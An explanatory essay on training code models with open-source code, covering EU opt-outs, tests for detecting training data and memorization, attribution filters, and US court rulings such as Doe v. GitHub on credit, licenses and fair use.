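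The case for an opt-out depends on what the author has already permitted. In version 1 of The Stack, it gave people who had licensed their code a second chance to object. For the unlicensed code in later versions, it has to substitute for consent, even from authors who don't know about it. heise online's *Only with opt-out* reports that GitHub trains on the Copilot interactions of individual users who don't object. GitHub has a direct relationship with those users, but the makers of The Stack have no such relationship with most of the authors whose code they use.

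### Reserving code under EU law

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access, including computer programs, for text and data mining, which means analyzing text or data by computer. Rightsholders can opt out by expressly reserving their works, for example in a machine-readable form if the works are online. Article 3 gives research organizations a separate exception for scientific research, and authors cannot opt out of that one.

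The AI Act connects this rule to model training by requiring companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to have a policy for identifying and respecting reservations.

Article 4 lets a collector copy code for mining unless the author has expressly opted out. The student who uploaded homework without a license hasn't opted out, so a company may copy it. The GPL doesn't mention mining, so Ana's project probably has no express opt-out either. But Article 4 covers only the copying needed for mining, so it doesn't give Hugging Face a right to publish the homework in a dataset.

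Programmers who want to reserve their code have no good way to do it on GitHub. Websites commonly use `robots.txt`, a file that lists what crawlers should avoid, but GitHub controls that file for its whole site. A programmer can put a reservation in a repository's README file, but a collector's software may not look for it there. A developer in the *Opt-out form* discussion asked for an equivalent of `robots.txt` for code repositories, and Delangue welcomed the idea. Such a file would still not protect pasted code, because Ben could copy `parser.c` from Ana's repository without copying her reservation.

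### Finding out what an undisclosed training set contains

Reservations and opt-outs are hard to enforce when companies keep their training data secret. The AI Act therefore also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's July 2025 template calls for the names of large public datasets and a list of the domains from which providers scraped the most content. A summary could mention The Stack or github.com but need not list individual repositories, so a developer could learn that a company had trained on GitHub code and still not know whether it had used hers. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

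Researchers have also tried to detect training code by testing the model itself. *Trained Without My Consent* (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) describes TraWiC, a method that hides text the programmer chose freely, such as variable names and comments, and has the model fill it in. A model that was not trained on the file may guess that a loop counter is called `i`, but it is unlikely to guess an odd name or the exact wording of a comment. A classifier then uses the number of correct guesses to predict whether the file was in the training data. TraWiC detected 83.87% of the files in the training data, compared with 47.64% for NiCad, a tool that looks for copied code.

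An author who wants to accuse a company also needs to know how often such a method wrongly flags files that were not in the training data. Suppose a model trained on 100 of 1,000 files. A test that detects 84% of those 100 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 900 will flag 84 files correctly and 90 incorrectly, so more than half of the accusations based on it will be false.

Small changes to code can make it even harder to detect whether a model was trained on it. To study this, researchers built CodeSnitch in 2025, a benchmark of 9,000 functions in three programming languages, each labeled as inside or outside the tested models' training data. They tested seven detection methods on eight code models, first with the original functions and then with altered ones. The alterations ranged from new formatting to rewritten code that does the same thing. People make similar changes when they copy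 code on GitHub.

Even a perfect test could not show which repository the company had copied. A model trained only on Ben's copy of Ana's `parser.c` could still complete most of her original.

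## Attribution and copyleft: the arguments and the court rulings

A model that reproduces parts of `parser.c` may leave out Ana's name and the GPL. Programmers who object to this usually argue in four steps:

1. Training copies code that is under copyright.
2. Copying such code requires a license.
3. The companies did not meet the conditions of the licenses.
4. The model, or the code it writes, is a derivative work of the training code, so copyleft terms apply to it too.

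An author who wants the model or its output released under the GPL needs all four steps, but one who only wants credit doesn't need step 4.

### Does training need a license?

Few people dispute that collectors copy protected code when they clone whole repositories and train models on the copies. Copyright protects the way a programmer expresses something, not the underlying idea or method, so a common two-line loop is usually free for anyone to use. But millions of complete files surely contain a lot of protected code.

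The companies mainly dispute step 2. In June 2021 Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, said that training on public data is fair use and that the output belongs to the person using the tool, as with a compiler. US courts decide fair use by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. A company can argue that it copies code to teach a model how people write programs, not to run Ana's parser or sell copies of it. It can also argue that copyright protects functional works like software less strongly than novels.

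A company that trains a code model can also cite *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), which the law firm Fenwick discusses in *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Accolade could copy Sega's video games to learn how to make compatible ones. But Accolade then wrote its own games, whereas a code model sometimes reproduces the code it trained on.

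The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software projects and enforces the GPL, rejected Friedman's position. In June 2022 its staff members Bradley Kuhn and Denver Gingerich urged developers to leave GitHub. They asked which court rulings supported Friedman and why, if licenses didn't matter, Microsoft had not trained Copilot on Windows and Office. The first question was a good one, because no US court had yet ruled on training a generative model. The second is weaker as a legal argument, because fair use may let a company copy code it can lawfully read but doesn't oblige it to expose its own secrets. Still, if Microsoft held back Windows because Copilot might leak it, Microsoft shared the objectors' worry.

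Matthew Butterick, a programmer and lawyer who now represents the plaintiffs in *Doe v. GitHub*, argued in October 2022 that Copilot would harm open-source communities, because programmers who get code without seeing where it came from have no reason to visit the project, report bugs or contribute. This harm is hard to fit into a fair use analysis, in which courts usually look for lost sales or license fees.

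GitHub could also rely on its terms of service. When Copilot came out, the terms let GitHub store, parse and analyze users' content as needed to provide its service and improve it over time. Training a coding assistant arguably counts as improvement. But the terms also barred GitHub from selling the content or using it outside the service, and they gave OpenAI no comparable rights. Users also can't grant rights they don't have, so if Ana had published her parser only on her own website, Ben could not have given GitHub her permission by uploading it.

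### What the licenses require

If training needs a license, using only permissively licensed code doesn't end the dispute, because most permissive licenses grant permission on the condition of attribution. The MIT License requires its copyright and permission notice in "all copies or substantial portions" of the software. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court treated similar terms in another open-source license as conditions, so someone who ignores them may be infringing copyright.

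Private training probably doesn't break these conditions. A company that clones Ana's repository gets her notices along with the code, and version 3 of the GPL sets no conditions on making and running copies that aren't passed on to others. The company risks breaking the conditions when it gives code to others, for example as a model's output. If Copilot writes 40 lines of a small MIT-licensed library without the notice, those lines may well be a substantial portion of the library, though three lines from a large library probably aren't.

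### Is the model a derivative work?

US law defines a derivative work as one based on an existing work, such as a translation or a film adaptation. A derivative work infringes only if it includes protected expression from the original. Output that closely follows Ana's code could meet this test, and a user who distributed that output would then need to follow the GPL. Most output doesn't resemble any particular file closely enough to meet the test.

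It is less clear whether the model itself counts as a copy of its training code. Its weights are numbers that nobody can read as source code, but if a prompt can make the model reproduce a file, the weights must contain that file in some form. In November 2025, the High Court in London held in a case about images that a model that doesn't store the works is not an infringing copy of them. The same month, a Munich court held that a model that had memorized song lyrics did contain copies.

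Even if a model is a derivative work of its training code, the company isn't automatically required to release it under the GPL. A court can instead award damages or order the company to stop distributing the model. Some licenses also conflict. The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, considers version 2 incompatible with Apache 2.0, so a model derived from code under each could not comply with both. If step 4 is right, it is a stronger argument against distributing such models at all than for putting them under copyleft.

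### Copies, variants and learned patterns

Much of the argument depends on what models actually write. Suppose `parser.c` has a 30-line function that reads dates. A model might produce:

- **A verbatim copy:** the same 30 lines. If the function is original enough for copyright, giving this to others requires permission or a defense such as fair use.
- **A close variant:** the same structure with renamed variables and a few changed statements. This can still infringe, because courts ask whether the protected parts are substantially similar.
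- **New code that uses a learned pattern:** a function that splits dates at the hyphens, as thousands of programs do. Copyright doesn't protect that method, even if the model learned it partly from Ana.

Early tests measured verbatim copying. Ziegler's study, which OpenAI cited for Codex, covered about 450,000 Python suggestions that Copilot made to GitHub employees in 2021. An automatic search flagged 473 for overlapping with training code, and Ziegler judged 41 of them to be real recitation. Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024) tried to extract code they had already identified as potentially extractable, and one model reproduced 47% of it. This rate is much higher than Ziegler's because of how they selected the code, whereas Ziegler counted ordinary suggestions.

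In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues also looked for code that a model had rewritten. They tested four open models on functions of 10 to 50 lines from the models' training data, in five programming languages. They kept functions with distinctive logic, such as hard-coded business rules, and used 5,000 from most datasets. Each model received a function's first line and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, then wrote the rest.

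To find near-verbatim copies, they compared the text. To find rewritten ones, a coding agent ran the original function *x* and the model's version *x\** on *N* = 10 inputs and calculated how often they behaved the same:

$$\text{SIM}_{\text{func}}(x, x^*) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{Exec}(x, I_k) = \text{Exec}(x^*, I_k)\right]$$

Here *I<sub>k</sub>* is an input, and Exec records what the function does with it, including errors and changes to files. Two versions that match on eight of ten inputs score 0.8, which was the threshold. A model could also reach that score by solving the problem independently, so Meeus and colleagues counted a function as memorized only if a reference model failed to reproduce it. The reference model was usually an earlier version that had not yet gone through the training stage in question.

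The study found near-verbatim memorization of 0.3% to 1.0% of the functions, or 15 to 50 in a set of 5,000. For another 0.3% to 3.4%, the model wrote code that behaved like the original but looked different. Text comparison missed over 90% of the functions that the execution test flagged. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3 had functional memorization rates 20% to 70% higher than those of the 7-billion-parameter version.

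These figures don't measure how often a programmer will receive copied code, because few people type the exact lines that precede a function in the training data. They may also understate how much a model has memorized in total. The reference model for StarCoder was StarCoderBase, which had already trained on the same Python files, so the test counted only the memorization added by further training.

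Not every function in the 0.3% to 3.4% group is a close variant in the legal sense. Some may be Ana's code with new variable names, while others may share only its logic. Copyright covers renamed code but generally not shared logic, although a company could still be harmed if the logic of its trading rules leaked.

### Filters and attribution search

In 2022 GitHub gave Copilot users a setting that blocks suggestions matching public code. It checks each suggestion and about 150 characters of surrounding code against public code on GitHub, and hides the suggestion if there is a match or near match. GitHub later added an option to show the matching repositories and their licenses instead, which at least lets a user add the missing notice.

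The filter can miss close variants. In October 2022 Tim Davis, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, reported that Copilot had produced large parts of his LGPL-licensed matrix code even though he had turned the filter on. Alex Graveley, one of Copilot's creators, replied that the output was similar to the original but different. The filter also can't find code that was never public on GitHub. When it shows a match, it may point to Ben's repository, which has the wrong license.

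BigCode's tool for StarCoder works in two steps, starting with a quick check of whether a piece of output appears in the training code. This check uses a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start as zero. To record a piece of training code, the program calculates several positions from its text and sets the bits there to one. To check a piece of output, it calculates positions from the output's text in the same way. If any of those bits is zero, that exact text is not in the filter. If all are one, it probably is, although other pieces of code may have set the same bits by chance.

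The second step is BigCode's full-text search of the training data, where the user can look up the source and license of any matching files. Li and colleagues could offer this because their training data was public, while a user of a closed model has to rely on the company that runs it. The quick check fails if the model changes a variable name. The user also still has to add the credit by hand.

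Neither tool is designed to find code that merely behaves like the original. The agent took two to five minutes per function to run both versions, which is far too slow for a tool that makes suggestions as people type. Meeus and colleagues found that a language model could judge similarity with less computation, but it missed about a third of the matches when set to flag only 1% of the non-matches. They suggest removing functions with similar meanings from the training data, since a model was more likely to memorize logic that appeared in many variants.

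### *Doe v. GitHub*

The programmers who sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2022 accused the companies of "software piracy on an unprecedented scale", as quoted by Courthouse News. Their main claim was under section 1202(b) of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which protects copyright management information (CMI), meaning the author names, copyright notices and license terms attached to a work. They didn't sue for copyright infringement, where they would have faced a fair use defense directly.

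Section 1202(b) forbids intentionally removing or altering copyright management information (CMI), or distributing copies of a work knowing that someone has removed its CMI without permission. It applies only if the person knows, or has reason to know, that this will help or hide an infringement. Each violation carries statutory damages of at least $2,500. In the original complaint, the plaintiffs assumed that each of Copilot's 1.2 million users had received one offending output and counted three violations per output, for a total of $9 billion.

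Judge Jon Tigar of the federal district court in Northern California narrowed the case in stages. In May 2023 he let the programmers seek an injunction because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk that the tools would reproduce their code, as Skadden's *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight Into How Courts View AI* (2024) explains. He dismissed most of the other claims, including fraud, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*. In June 2024 he dismissed the section 1202(b) claim for the last time, holding that the section covers only identical copies and that the programmers had not plausibly alleged any, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024) reports.

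He then allowed an early appeal on whether section 1202(b) has this "identicality" requirement. A company could avoid liability under such a requirement by changing one variable name, but without it the section might cover anyone who writes something similar to an existing work and leaves out the original author's name. The News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, urged the Ninth Circuit to reject the requirement and accused GitHub of removing CMI on a massive scale. Bersh (2026), in the *Stanford Law Review*, proposed keeping the requirement for language models, so that companies would be liable only for output that exactly matches training data.

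The Ninth Circuit ruled for the companies on September 16, 2026. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* (2026), Judge Eric Miller wrote that the programmers had standing to sue because they faced a real enough risk of injury, but that they had not shown that Copilot removes copyright management information from anything. By the programmers' own account, Copilot predicts likely code from statistical patterns. The court concluded that such tools "create new works that never contained that information".

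Under this reasoning, how the code was produced matters more than how closely it matches the original. Ben removes CMI if he deletes the notice from his copy of `parser.c`, but Copilot doesn't if it generates the same lines from its weights, even though Ana loses her credit either way. A coding agent that downloads her file and deletes the notice while adding the code to a project would be more like Ben. The ruling also leaves some room for claims about similar code. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), an article by a technology trade group that had filed a brief supporting the companies, notes that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed CMI, and that the ruling is not a blanket defense for AI-generated code.

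The programmers also argued that the companies had removed CMI from their code during training. The court didn't decide this because, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, the programmers had not given sufficient notice that they wanted to pursue the theory. Other programmers could still raise it, and they might have better facts. Meta, for example, removed file headers, and probably many copyright notices with them, from LLaMA's training code.

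They would probably still have to deal with fair use. In a case that authors brought against Meta over their books, Judge Chhabria (2025) rejected a similar CMI claim, reasoning that if the training was fair use, there was no infringement for Meta to enable or conceal.

In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) welcomed the decision as a win for internet users and programmers. He thinks the programmers who sued tried to stretch a narrow rule into a new source of liability. He is right that Congress prohibited removing credit and did not create a general duty to give it. But the programmers' grievance is real, because their licenses do require credit.

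The programmers' two remaining claims are about contracts. One is that the companies broke the open-source licenses by leaving out the names, notices and license terms. The other is that GitHub sold users' code in violation of its own policies. The appeal covered neither, so the district court still has to decide both. The license claim is closer to what most objectors care about than the DMCA claim was. Even if the programmers win, damages may be small, because it is hard to put a price on missing credit for free software.

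### Fair use in other training cases

US courts have disagreed about fair use in AI training, and none of the main rulings concerns open-source code. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarizes two decisions about books from a federal court in California. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training a language model was fair use but that building a library from pirated books was not, and the parties settled. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria thought such training would usually not be fair use, but ruled for Meta because the authors had presented a weak case. In September 2026 the Third Circuit, an appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used 2,243 of Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal points to train a search tool. Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc.* (2026)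 that Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw, the source of the summaries, and that its tool did not generate new text. Ross has asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. The Third Circuit's decision doesn't bind courts in California, and the two California decisions don't bind other judges. The GitHub programmers also allege nearly verbatim copies, whereas the judge in *Bartz* had no evidence of infringing output. A court weighing market harm to open-source code would have to decide what counts as harm when the author gives the code away and asks only for credit or for changes to stay open.
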